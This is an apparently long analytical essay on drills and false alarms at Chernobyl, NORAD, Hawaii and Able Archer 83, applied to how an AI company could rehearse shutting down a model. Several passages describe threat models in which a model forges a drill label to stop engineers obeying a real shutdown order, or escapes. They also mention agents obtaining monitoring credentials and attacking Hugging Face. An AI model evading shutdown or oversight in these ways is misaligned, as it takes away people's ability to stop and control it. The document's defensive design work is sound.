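At Chernobyl, the most serious gap was the lack of a safe way to abandon the test. The commission believed that an emergency shutdown at any time after about 00:30, almost an hour before the test began, might have damaged the core. Abandoning the test at 01:00 by pressing the emergency shutdown button might therefore not have saved the reactor. A stop condition has to apply while stopping is still safe, which at Chernobyl meant before the operators raised so many control rods.

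Two of Netflix's simpler rules would also have prevented the test. One bans experiments during a disruption, which would have applied once the reactor's power had collapsed, and the other limits them to working hours, which would have ruled out a test at 01:23 on a Saturday.

Facebook's engineers might have avoided the outage by running the capacity check on one part of the backbone first, but their backup route would still have depended on the network it was supposed to replace. Google did better when a faulty configuration change crashed its services worldwide. Some engineers went to secure rooms with separate access to Google's systems, and the company's backup communications kept working. Even so, Google concluded that its engineers needed more practice with the backup tools.

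### Applying the safeguards to an AI service

An AI company could meet most of these conditions by shutting down only part of its service. It could cut off a random 1% of users for a few minutes, after excluding customers, such as hospitals, for whom even that would be dangerous. Like Google, it should record each exemption as a failure. The list of exemptions would show whom a real shutdown would hurt and whom to reconnect first.

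Choosing a stop condition would be harder for an AI company than for Netflix, where a failed video start is close to the harm that matters. An AI company can count the requests it fails to answer, but it may not know what customers were using the answers for. It could give affected customers a phone number and end the test if any of them reported serious harm. The test would also need a short time limit, since some customers wouldn't notice the harm until later.

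A drill is safer if staff can cancel the shutdown with one command, but in a real emergency that command could put a dangerous model back online. Netflix doesn't have this conflict. The AI company could make the drill's cancel command work only on the machines in the drill, and only until the drill ends.

Staff also need to be able to abort a test without using the service they have just stopped. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe Google making this mistake in 2017 in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*. Teams had planned to manage incidents over Google's own chat and video services, but the incident logged 350 million users out of their devices and services. AI companies may face a worse version if their engineers use the model they are shutting down to read alerts and write commands. A company could check for this by having its emergency team work without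 the model for an afternoon before running any test that affects customers.

A company rehearsing a complete shutdown can keep every safeguard except small scope. Facebook's drills covered whole regions, but its worst outage came from a failure on a larger scale. Walcer and colleagues recommend testing whether a service can recover from a full shutdown, but this is much easier to test for one service than for everything a company runs.

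AI companies regularly retire old models, which gives them an unusual opportunity for a live test. Once customers have moved to a newer model, a company could use its real kill switch to stop the old one everywhere at once. This would test whether the command reaches every machine, including rented ones and forgotten copies like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, with little disruption to users. It wouldn't test how customers cope with a sudden loss of service, or whether the company could restart safely under heavy demand. The company would also need to check beforehand that the command couldn't stop its current models, or it might repeat Google's experience with the empty list.

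## Drills mistaken for real attacks by those running them: NORAD in 1979 and Hawaii in 2018

A drill can do harm without breaking any equipment if the people involved believe the emergency is real. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on live American warning screens, and the military launched aircraft in response. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. In both cases, the confusion began on the side running the test. Other countries can also misread an exercise, and historians still dispute how close NATO's Able Archer exercise came to causing a war in 1983.

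### The simulated attack of November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, gathered satellite and radar data at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers passed warnings automatically to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

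On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation somehow reached the live warning display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. The Archive says elsewhere, based on later releases, that the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

The most detailed official account is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass missile raid. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone meeting one level below the one that would have included the president. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him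 on board.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the warning system's satellites, which detected the heat of missile engines, and its radars, which tracked the missiles, were working normally and had detected none. Officers could check the display against the sensors because some sensors sent their data directly to the command posts as well as through NORAD.

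Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

Accounts also differ over the military response. Kimball (2019) wrote that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but his memo is probably the better source because it was secret, he admitted several mistakes in it, and it dates from the same month as the false alarm. In a famous story, a 3 a.m. call about 2,200 missiles woke Carter's national security adviser. Kimball dates the call to June 1980, but the National Security Archive placed it in November 1979. June seems more likely, since that month's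 first false alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overruled a computer's mistake under pressure. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if there had been a political crisis. He has a good point, because the sensors showed nothing that day, which made the false attack about as easy to recognise as it could have been.

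### A separate place to test

NORAD never established that someone had loaded the wrong tape, although newspapers reported it. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused the money. After the alarm, it got a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, with equipment that worked like the live system's. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* put the facility's cost at $16 million and concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again, because NORAD no longer tested software on the live system.

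That fix was sensible and worked whether the original cause was human or mechanical, but some tests still needed real equipment. Brown had assured Carter in November that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the danger of a repeat. The following March, before the new facility was ready, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a new radar site classified a simulated missile as real on 5 March, and a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position on 6 March.

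No forces reacted either time. Before the test on 6 March, NORAD had given everyone involved 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights to show that a test was under way, and opened a telephone line between the command posts. Staff recognised the mistake at once. This is good evidence that clearly marking a test can limit the harm when test data escapes. Both tests also involved sensor sites that a copy of NORAD's computers couldn't replace.

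A copy also can't reveal a fault in one particular machine. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check its lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty component replaced some of the zeros with twos, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines.

NORAD then ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. According to Hart and Goldwater's report to a Senate committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the error recurred on 6 June, other command posts again received false missile warnings, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD later gave its line checks a format that contained no missile numbers.

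### Hawaii's missile alert

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began practising for a missile attack in 2017. It had no plan for cancelling an alert, according to a state review described in Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018).

On the morning of 13 January 2018, the midnight shift supervisor held a drill without warning the staff. TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds* reports that the drill was deliberately timed for the handover to the day shift. This was realistic, since an attack could come at an awkward moment, but it also left nobody in charge. According to McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, found that the midnight supervisor had mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes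 beforehand, and not in writing. The day supervisor thought it was for the midnight staff and wasn't in the room when it began.

The Hawaii drill started with a recorded message that contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" but also the text of a real missile alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One day-shift officer later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. He said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise" (Maui Now, 2018). His colleagues all understood that it was a drill. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators couldn't fully assess his account.

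The officer opened the alert software, where the live and test alerts were in the same drop-down menu. He chose the live one and clicked "yes" when asked to confirm, a prompt that also appeared for tests. If his statement is true, he meant to send a live alert, so a clearer menu wouldn't have helped. The design was still poor and could easily have caused a false alert on another day.

Most broadcasters and all four national mobile networks in Hawaii passed the alert on within seconds, as they were supposed to. It told people to seek immediate shelter. What followed was much slower:

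| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it, having been delayed because he didn't know his Twitter password |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the emergency alert systems |

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew within two minutes that its 2018 missile alert was false but took 38 minutes to correct it, and almost all of that delay came from being unable to tell people (WABE, *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*; FCC, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, 2018). The drill's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Staff could have written a correction months earlier and practised sending it in a closed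 test system in an afternoon.

Hawaii's governor suspended all further drills until the state's emergency management agency had analysed what went wrong, and the agency began requiring two people to send any test or real alert, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Before making a drill more realistic, organisers should consider that one bad drill can stop an organisation from practising at all.

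### Why each case needed a different safeguard

People at NORAD responded sensibly to false information from their equipment, whereas in Hawaii the equipment worked as designed but a person misunderstood his instructions. A safeguard against one kind of error might have done little to prevent the other.

McGinnis said that requiring a second officer to approve the alert would have prevented it, since only one officer was confused. That is almost certainly right for Hawaii, though a second officer would have been much less useful if the recording had misled both. At NORAD, a second officer looking at the same screen would have seen the same missiles, so confirmation had to come from a source that the test data hadn't reached.

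Separate drill equipment would have kept the simulated attack off NORAD's live screens, but it would not have stopped the officer in Hawaii, who thought missiles were coming and would have looked for the live alert system wherever it was. To stop him, Hawaii's emergency management agency would have had to block live alerts from his desk during the drill, which would have been dangerous if a real attack had come at the same time.

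The table compares four safeguards and what each takes away from the realism of a drill.

| Safeguard | NORAD, 1979 | Hawaii, 2018 | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | Would have prevented the alarm | Might not have stopped an officer who believed the attack was real | The drill can't find faults in the live equipment or its connections |
| Unmistakable labels | Would have let staff recognise the simulation at once | Would probably have prevented the alert | People know that nothing is at stake, so they may act more calmly or less urgently |
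| Independent confirmation | Worked: other sensors showed no attack | Would have prevented the alert | People who check will discover the drill, which may end it early |
| A prepared cancellation message | Less important, because the warning stayed within the military | Could have cut the 38 minutes to a few | Very little, though staff may wait for the cancellation instead of acting |

Clear labels probably prevent the most confusion for the least effort. KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC recommended that organisers stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills. Dropping the phrase takes almost no effort, but it means staff no longer practise with the exact wording of a real alert. The label also has to be hard to miss. In Hawaii, repeating "exercise" three times wasn't enough when another part of the message contradicted it.

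Independent confirmation is the safeguard that organisers should be most reluctant to weaken. They might fake the second source as well to keep people from discovering a drill, for example by simulating the satellites and radars along with NORAD's display. That would make the drill more convincing, but if the simulated data reached the live warning system, officers would have lost the evidence that ended the 1979 alarm in minutes.

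Cancelling an alarm can also go wrong if staff haven't prepared for it. The duty officer at the Pentagon had no way to end the alarm of 3 June 1980 without also appearing to move towards war. The officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but this also signalled the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The plane left after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, according to Hart and Goldwater.

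False alarms can also make people slower to respond to real attacks. Brown raised this concern with Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's officers already had plenty of reason to be sceptical, since in 1979 they held 78 conferences, about one every five days, on possible threats to North America, and none of the threats turned out to be an attack.

### A drill order to stop an AI model

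Suppose an AI company wants to practise stopping one of its models. The person leading the drill sends "Stop all copies of the model" through the paging system used for real orders, and adds "This is a drill" at the end. Using the real system tests whether the message reaches the right engineers, but it could go wrong in both of the ways described above. Software that carries out stop orders automatically might act on the command despite the last sentence, just as NORAD's computers treated a simulation as an attack. Or an engineer might see only the first line on a phone and shut down a service that millions of people are using.

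An engineer could also mistake a real shutdown order for a drill. If the company holds a drill every month and has one real emergency in five years, it will issue 60 drill orders for every real one. An engineer who assumes that every unclear message is a drill will be right about 98% of the time, but will treat the real order as a drill too.

The company could keep the shared paging system but separate the commands. A drill order would carry a digital key that only a group of test servers accepts, so neither an engineer nor a program could use it to stop the live model. However, the drill wouldn't show whether the live servers carry out a real order, so the company would have to check that separately, for example by using the real command to stop a model it is retiring.

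A drill order should begin with its label, as in "EXERCISE: stop the model on the test servers". The order's digital signature should also cover the label. Otherwise, an AI that had broken into the paging system could add the word "exercise" to a real order and persuade engineers to ignore it. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool in July 2026. Engineers should treat any order without a valid drill label as real.

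That rule prevents some useful surprise drills, such as a planted alert that a company may want to send engineers without telling them it is a drill. The company could do this more safely by having the engineers work on a copy of the control system during that shift, with someone watching who can step in before they try to use the real one. Someone would still have to tell them about the drill if they tried to phone customers or the government.

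To confirm the message, a second engineer should do more than reread it. They could phone the person who supposedly sent it, using a number from the emergency plan, and look at what the model is doing on the servers. If the check took five minutes, a model working at the speed of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take about 13 more actions. That delay is acceptable for avoiding a mistaken worldwide shutdown, but not for stopping a single group of servers, which one engineer should be able to do immediately. If nobody answers the phone within five minutes, the wider shutdown should go ahead, because the company can reverse a mistaken shutdown more easily than it can recover a model that has escaped.

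Finally, the company should write its correction before the drill and be ready to send it to everyone who might have received the mistaken order or lost service. Staff could practise sending it to volunteers and time how long it takes. The correction should inform people that the order was a mistake, but it shouldn't restart the model automatically, because anyone who could forge a correction could then undo a real shutdown.

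## Able Archer 83 and the dispute over how close it came to war

In November 1983, during an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO staff practised requesting and approving the use of nuclear weapons against the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Parts of the Soviet air force responded by arming aircraft. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in the Soviet Union mistook the exercise for a real attack. Nobody running the exercise made that mistake, unlike people at NORAD earlier and in Hawaii later.

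### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages without deploying troops. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of exercises that did involve troops. For one of them, Reforger, the United States flew about 16,000 soldiers to Europe.

In the scenario, as Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, describes it, fighting between Soviet and American proxies in the Middle East drew in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway then fell to the Soviet side. By 6 November the enemy, called "Orange", had attacked NATO and used chemical weapons across Europe. All of this was in the script before the players began work on 7 November. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, gives the rest of the timetable, mostly from a summary by NATO's military headquarters:

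| Date | What the players did |
|---|---|
| 7 November | NATO's commander asked for political guidance on using nuclear weapons |
| 8 November | He requested a limited strike on fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries, and players standing in for politicians approved it |
| 9 November | NATO "used" the weapons, Orange kept advancing, and the commander requested a second strike |
| 10 November | The stand-in politicians approved it |
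| 11 November | NATO carried out the second strike, and the exercise ended on schedule |

Several accounts say Able Archer 83 began on 2 or 3 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrected the date to 7 November, based on a US Air Force report written just after the exercise. The earlier dates may come from counting NATO's preparatory messages as part of the exercise. Those messages would help explain why Soviet forces reacted before 7 November.

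The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones in several ways. A British report of March 1984, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, lists three:

- Staff used substantially different procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war.
- Headquarters sent more messages to the commands below them.
- Messages before the exercise took imaginary forces from normal readiness through each phase of alert. In earlier years, the forces had been at general alert from the start.

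According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Staff practised moving to an alternate war headquarters, where they wore gas masks and chemical suits. Officers repeatedly called flights by B-52 bombers "strikes", and the Air Force report warned that this could lead an eavesdropper to think the bombers had a nuclear role. Jones counts the Reforger airlift as another new feature, although it was the fifteenth Reforger exercise.

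### Why the Soviet leadership was already anxious

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). The KGB and its allies began looking for signs of an attack under a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, says the signs they eventually listed included troop movements, full car parks in Washington, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

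Andropov became the Soviet leader in November 1982. By the following autumn he was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August. This later worried American analysts because he was probably the only person who could authorise the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice.

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that the Soviet authorities had been convinced it was a spy plane. They had therefore misjudged an intruder's purpose only two months before Able Archer.

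NATO was also about to start deploying new American missiles in Western Europe, in late November. The commander of Soviet missile defences later called them a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Soviet leaders feared that the missiles could destroy their command system before they had time to respond. Soviet planners also expected any surprise NATO attack to begin under cover of a large exercise.

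### How Soviet forces reacted

On the evening of 2 November, several days before Able Archer officially started, the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. It ordered each regiment to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. According to *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), at least 108 aircraft were on alert if every regiment complied. A later American intelligence report described an alert throughout the Soviet 4th Air Army, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The chief of the Soviet Air Forces, not a local commander, had ordered it.

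The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the US president on intelligence, listed other measures in a report completed in 1990. The State Department quotes much of the list:

- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- The air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat.
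- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.
- About a third of Soviet air force units took measures similar to those in the forward areas.

American intelligence found no sign of a large-scale Warsaw Pact mobilisation. According to a CIA memo, the Soviet Union's strategic forces did not adopt the same posture as its air units in East Germany and Poland. This is important evidence against the most alarming accounts, since a government expecting nuclear war would have reason to prepare more than those air units.

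### Perroots's decision

On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, read a report that the Soviet fighter-bombers were on alert. At least one squadron had reported an unexpected problem with weight and balance, so his analysts thought it was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to make more of his own aircraft ready for combat. Perroots advised him to keep watching, because there was too little evidence to justify raising the real alert level.

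Perroots's advice was good, but he gave it without knowing some of the most worrying facts. The report on the 4th Air Army didn't appear until 2 December. The US warning system missed the suspension of flights for about a week, partly because the suspension coincided with a weekend and then the 7 November holiday marking the Russian Revolution. Perroots later wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised if he had known everything.

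Perroots also learned afterwards that KGB analysts had expected NATO to attack while its forces were in "State Orange", one of its alert levels. When he spoke to Minter, American forces were simulating State Orange and practising getting combat aircraft ready at several bases, including his own. If Minter had ordered real preparations, Soviet observers would have seen the simulated alert become partly real.

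The Board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The CIA memo, a reply to Perroots quoted by the State Department, described his account as paradoxical because he believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons. The CIA staff also took seriously his worry that another officer might recommend a precautionary alert in similar circumstances. Better intelligence would not necessarily have made that less likely. An officer who knew that the 4th Air Army was on alert, but not why, might have had more reason than Perroots to raise his own forces' alert level.

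### The Board's case that the danger was serious

American intelligence agencies were initially confident that the Soviet Union had not expected a war. In May 1984 they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their analysts reasoned that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had feared an attack.

Perroots disagreed and circulated a memo about the episode as he retired in January 1989. The memo prompted the Board to review hundreds of documents and interview more than 75 American and British officials. In 1990 the Board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It found that at least some Soviet forces had apparently prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise.

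The Board's criticism of the 1984 analysts is convincing. The analysts had treated the absence of further warning signs as strong evidence against wider Soviet preparations, although the agencies had been slow to notice the signs that existed. If an analyst thought there was a 20% chance of such preparations and a 90% chance of detecting them, finding nothing would reduce the 20% to about 2%. If the chance of detection was only 50%, finding nothing would reduce it to about 11%, which is too high to dismiss when the possible outcome is nuclear war.

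But the Board was less certain about how afraid the Soviets were than some later accounts suggest. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had worried the Soviet side but found the depth of that concern "difficult to gauge". It said the situation could have become extremely dangerous through faulty intelligence or a series of coincidences. It didn't find that Soviet leaders had decided to attack or come close to it.

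The documents that Jones collected make the Board's concern more plausible, because they show that Able Archer was less routine than its defenders had claimed. But most of them are Western. A report that a NATO officer used the word "strike" is evidence that a Soviet listener could have heard it, but it doesn't show whether anyone did or how they interpreted it.

Some Soviet evidence also supports the Board. The Soviet General Staff wrote in a confidential article in February 1984, since published by the National Security Archive, that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from real preparations for large-scale aggression. The article covers the whole year's exercises, so it is better evidence of a general worry than of panic over Able Archer.

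### Miles's case that leaders did not expect an attack

Miles argues that the war scare is a myth. He uses interviews with Soviet officials and archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, which most of the alarming accounts had neglected. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Vojtech Mastny and other historians have also disputed that the exercise nearly led to war.

One of his arguments is that RYaN, which several writers had described as the system that set off the alarm, was in 1983 still largely a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN "have yet to be taken". RYaN's final list of 292 indicators dates from 1986.

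This is strong evidence that the Kremlin received no computer-generated warning to prepare for war. It is weaker evidence that RYaN played no part, because the KGB had begun sending instructions to its foreign stations in February 1983, and officers could report a suspicious alert at an American base without waiting for the computer.

Miles's evidence about the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, is more persuasive. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down, even though Andropov was absent. After Able Archer, it met on 15 and 24 November and discussed mainly domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to his attention. If the leadership had believed a nuclear attack was imminent, someone would presumably have remembered it.

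Soviet officers had also shown that they could dismiss a false alarm. On 26 September, a satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. Miles argues that commanders who lived in constant fear of attack would have challenged him. That inference is reasonable, though the airliner case shows that Soviet forces didn't always assume an ambiguous signal was harmless.

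Miles also cites East German and Czechoslovak reports that calmly treated Able Archer as an exercise. An East German overview explained that the nuclear escalation in the script did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. But its title refers to Wintex-Cimex 83, a related exercise that NATO held in March, and the East German defence minister gave his briefing in September. These documents show that the Warsaw Pact knew what to expect, which would have been reassuring, but they are poor evidence of how Soviet commanders felt in the second week of November.

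Miles's explanation of the air force alert is the least convincing part of his argument. He thinks the alert reflected an awareness of NATO's exercises and a wish to remind Washington that the Soviet Union could respond. However, the Board found that the Soviets had ordered many of the measures to be carried out secretly. A secret suspension of flights would be a strange way to send a message, especially since American intelligence missed the suspension for a week.

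The alert doesn't prove that anyone expected an attack. A commander who thought there was a 1% chance of one might still arm some aircraft, because being caught unprepared would be so damaging. The air force could have taken precautions against a surprise attack that the political leaders thought very unlikely. This reading fits most of the evidence on both sides, although it leaves open how much the leaders knew about the precautions.

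### What rests on documents and what rests on memory

The dispute has lasted partly because some of its most important claims come from people recalling events years later. The table separates these claims from those based on records made at the time.

| Claim | Main evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet air units prepared nuclear weapons | American intelligence reports from November and December 1983 | The public has seen them mainly through later quotations |
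| KGB headquarters warned that a strike could follow a decision within 7 to 10 days | A telegram of 5 November 1983 | Published in English without a copy of the Russian original |
| The KGB told its stations that American bases were on alert, perhaps before an attack | The memory of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain | Nobody has published the telegram, which he dated to 8 or 9 November |
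| The Politburo did not discuss an attack | Records of its meetings, and officials' later interviews | Andropov was working from his sickbed |
| The Soviet alert ended on 9 November | Later testimony and historians' accounts | The Board thought it ended by 11 November |
| NATO kept senior leaders out to reassure Moscow | The memory of Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane | The defence secretary didn't remember it, and NATO's historian denied it |

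The date the Soviet alert ended is evidence of whether Soviet commanders feared a real strike. In the exercise, NATO first simulated using nuclear weapons on 9 November. Miles argues that commanders who feared a real strike would have been unlikely to end the alert that day. If they waited until the exercise ended on 11 November, their behaviour fits the Board's account better. American photographs from about 9 November show armed aircraft on alert in East Germany, but they don't show when the order to stand down came.

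Gordievsky's account poses problems for both sides. Much of the popular story depends on him, but he knew nothing about the air force alert, as Perroots emphasised twice. The evidence for the alert is therefore independent of him and would remain even if his telegram were discredited.

In an interview published by Jones, Sergei Akhromeyev, who in 1983 was the second most senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, said he didn't remember Able Archer. Sceptics treat this as evidence that the exercise caused no alarm, but in the same interview he called Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous of NATO's exercises. Soviet officers may have thought of Able Archer as part of Autumn Forge and not remembered its separate name. Yet Akhromeyev also said that he had felt no immediate threat of war, which confusion over the name wouldn't explain.

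Many of the records that could settle these questions are still secret. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to historians. The published version of the Board's report leaves out almost all the intercepted communications and several of the Soviet military measures. Two British assessments were also unavailable in full when Jones and Miles wrote. According to Barrass, who served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, one of them expressed even less alarm than the 1984 American estimate.

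The State Department published the text of Perroots's memo in an official history in February 2021. The CIA then refused to release the original, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in June 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Nat’l Sec. Archive v. CIA* (2024). In 2025 the State Department deleted the memo and related material, 15 pages in all, from its history. Historians can still read the copies that the National Security Archive has put back online, but they cannot check them against the original.

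### Why greater realism made the exercise more ambiguous

NATO had good reasons to make its exercises more realistic. In the Wintex-Cimex exercise that March, its communications equipment rejected 251 of the 522 teletype messages that the Pentagon sent to NATO headquarters. Organisers also found that the American nuclear part of the exercise caused confusion. Practising new procedures over working communications could reveal such faults.

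However, Soviet intelligence was listening to the same communications. A general on the Soviet staff later said that his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear-release system every hour and believed they would recognise an order to use the weapons. Their confidence must have depended partly on knowing what normal traffic looked like. New message formats would make such an order harder to recognise, although Miles rejects the claim that the formats left the Warsaw Pact unable to follow the exercise.

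The gradual rise through the alert phases created a similar problem. An exercise that begins at general alert is plainly artificial, because NATO could not have reached that level overnight. One that starts from normal readiness and climbs step by step gives staff better practice, but to outsiders it looks more like the approach to a real war. Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, recognised the difficulty as an observer. He recalled becoming alarmed by an annual North Korean exercise and asking, "What if it isn't?"

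Before Able Archer began, the NATO commander decided to reduce the level of the simulated nuclear exchange. The Air Force report gives no reason. NATO's later summary attributes the reduction to the scenario, which started at a low level of crisis and so left less time for nuclear play than in previous years. If that is right, the reduction was not meant to ease Soviet fears, and the low starting point also introduced the suspicious climb through the alert phases.

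The absence of senior leaders is harder to interpret. McFarlane said he and Weinberger had agreed to leave out the president, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff so that this was "clearly an exercise". Miles accepts this account, but NATO's historian wrote that nobody had ever planned to involve national leaders. Either way, the leaders' absence could reassure Soviet observers only if those observers noticed it. In March, American officials had asked for more senior players because they wanted to practice bringing a coalition from crisis to war. Leaving senior leaders out made the exercise less alarming but also less useful as practice for that transition.

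Perroots suggested the less disruptive change of moving Able Archer away from the 7 November holiday. Soviet missile crews were told to expect a higher risk of attack around the holiday, while American analysts could mistake a secret suspension of flights for a day off. Holding the exercise a few weeks earlier or later would have removed both sources of confusion without reducing the staff's practice.

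## Announcing exercises in advance, and how an AI shutdown drill could look to a rival

Able Archer 83 became famous because the exercise may have looked like preparation for war. Mistaking real preparations for an exercise has done more damage. In 1973 Israel mistook Egypt's war preparations for an exercise, and in 2022 Russia used exercises as a cover story before invading Ukraine. Governments have tried to prevent both kinds of mistake by announcing exercises in advance, with limited success. A national AI shutdown drill would probably need some form of notice too, because a rival state could see much of it without knowing its purpose.

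### Egypt's exercises before the October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. From May to August, Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israel had prepared for battle each time, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026). When no attack came, Israel gradually became less alert. In September Egypt called up reservists for another exercise, which revived Israeli fears. But on 4 October it began sending reservists home and gave leave to soldiers who wanted to go on pilgrimage to Mecca. Egypt's general staff knew that Israel was watching the pilgrims.

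According to notes on the annotation website Hypothesis, the exercise was code-named Tahrir 41, and the Egyptian press announced it for 1 to 7 October, a period that included the day of the attack. The notes also describe a briefing in which Aryeh Shalev, a senior Israeli intelligence officer, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the build-up was an exercise. He used the earlier false alarms as a reason to dismiss this one, reminding her that military intelligence had been right in May.

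American analysts made the same mistake. In a CIA briefing quoted by Tablet, they noted that the exercises seemed larger and more realistic than previous ones, but they saw no preparations for an offensive. They suggested that Egypt might have put its air force on alert in case Israel reacted to the exercise. Charles Allen, who helped write a 4 October report that called major hostilities unlikely, said decades later that he didn't know why the analysts hadn't given more warning (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

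The exercises were only part of the reason for the surprise. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, Israeli intelligence had considered an Egyptian attack unlikely since the ceasefire of August 1970, and the United States largely followed Israel's assessments. King Hussein of Jordan had also met Meir in September, although Brookings notes that exactly what he told her is still disputed. Penney (2012) recounts in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that an American review that December found the intelligence inconclusive but "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate".

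Keeley (2023) argues in *NSA Was Right* that the U.S. National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had correctly concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. If so, the exercises misled people who relied on troop movements more than people who had evidence of Egypt's plans. The agency evidently didn't persuade the analysts who wrote the briefings.

### How frequent exercises weaken a warning

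A short calculation shows why repeated exercises are such good cover. When analysts see suspicious activity, they should update the odds of an attack as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the activity before an attack ÷ chance of it in a quiet week)

Suppose the odds of an attack this week are 1 to 100, and troops always gather at the border before an attack. If they also gather there in 10% of quiet weeks, seeing them raises the odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. If frequent exercises bring troops to the border in 50% of quiet weeks, seeing them raises the odds only to 1 to 50, or about 2%.

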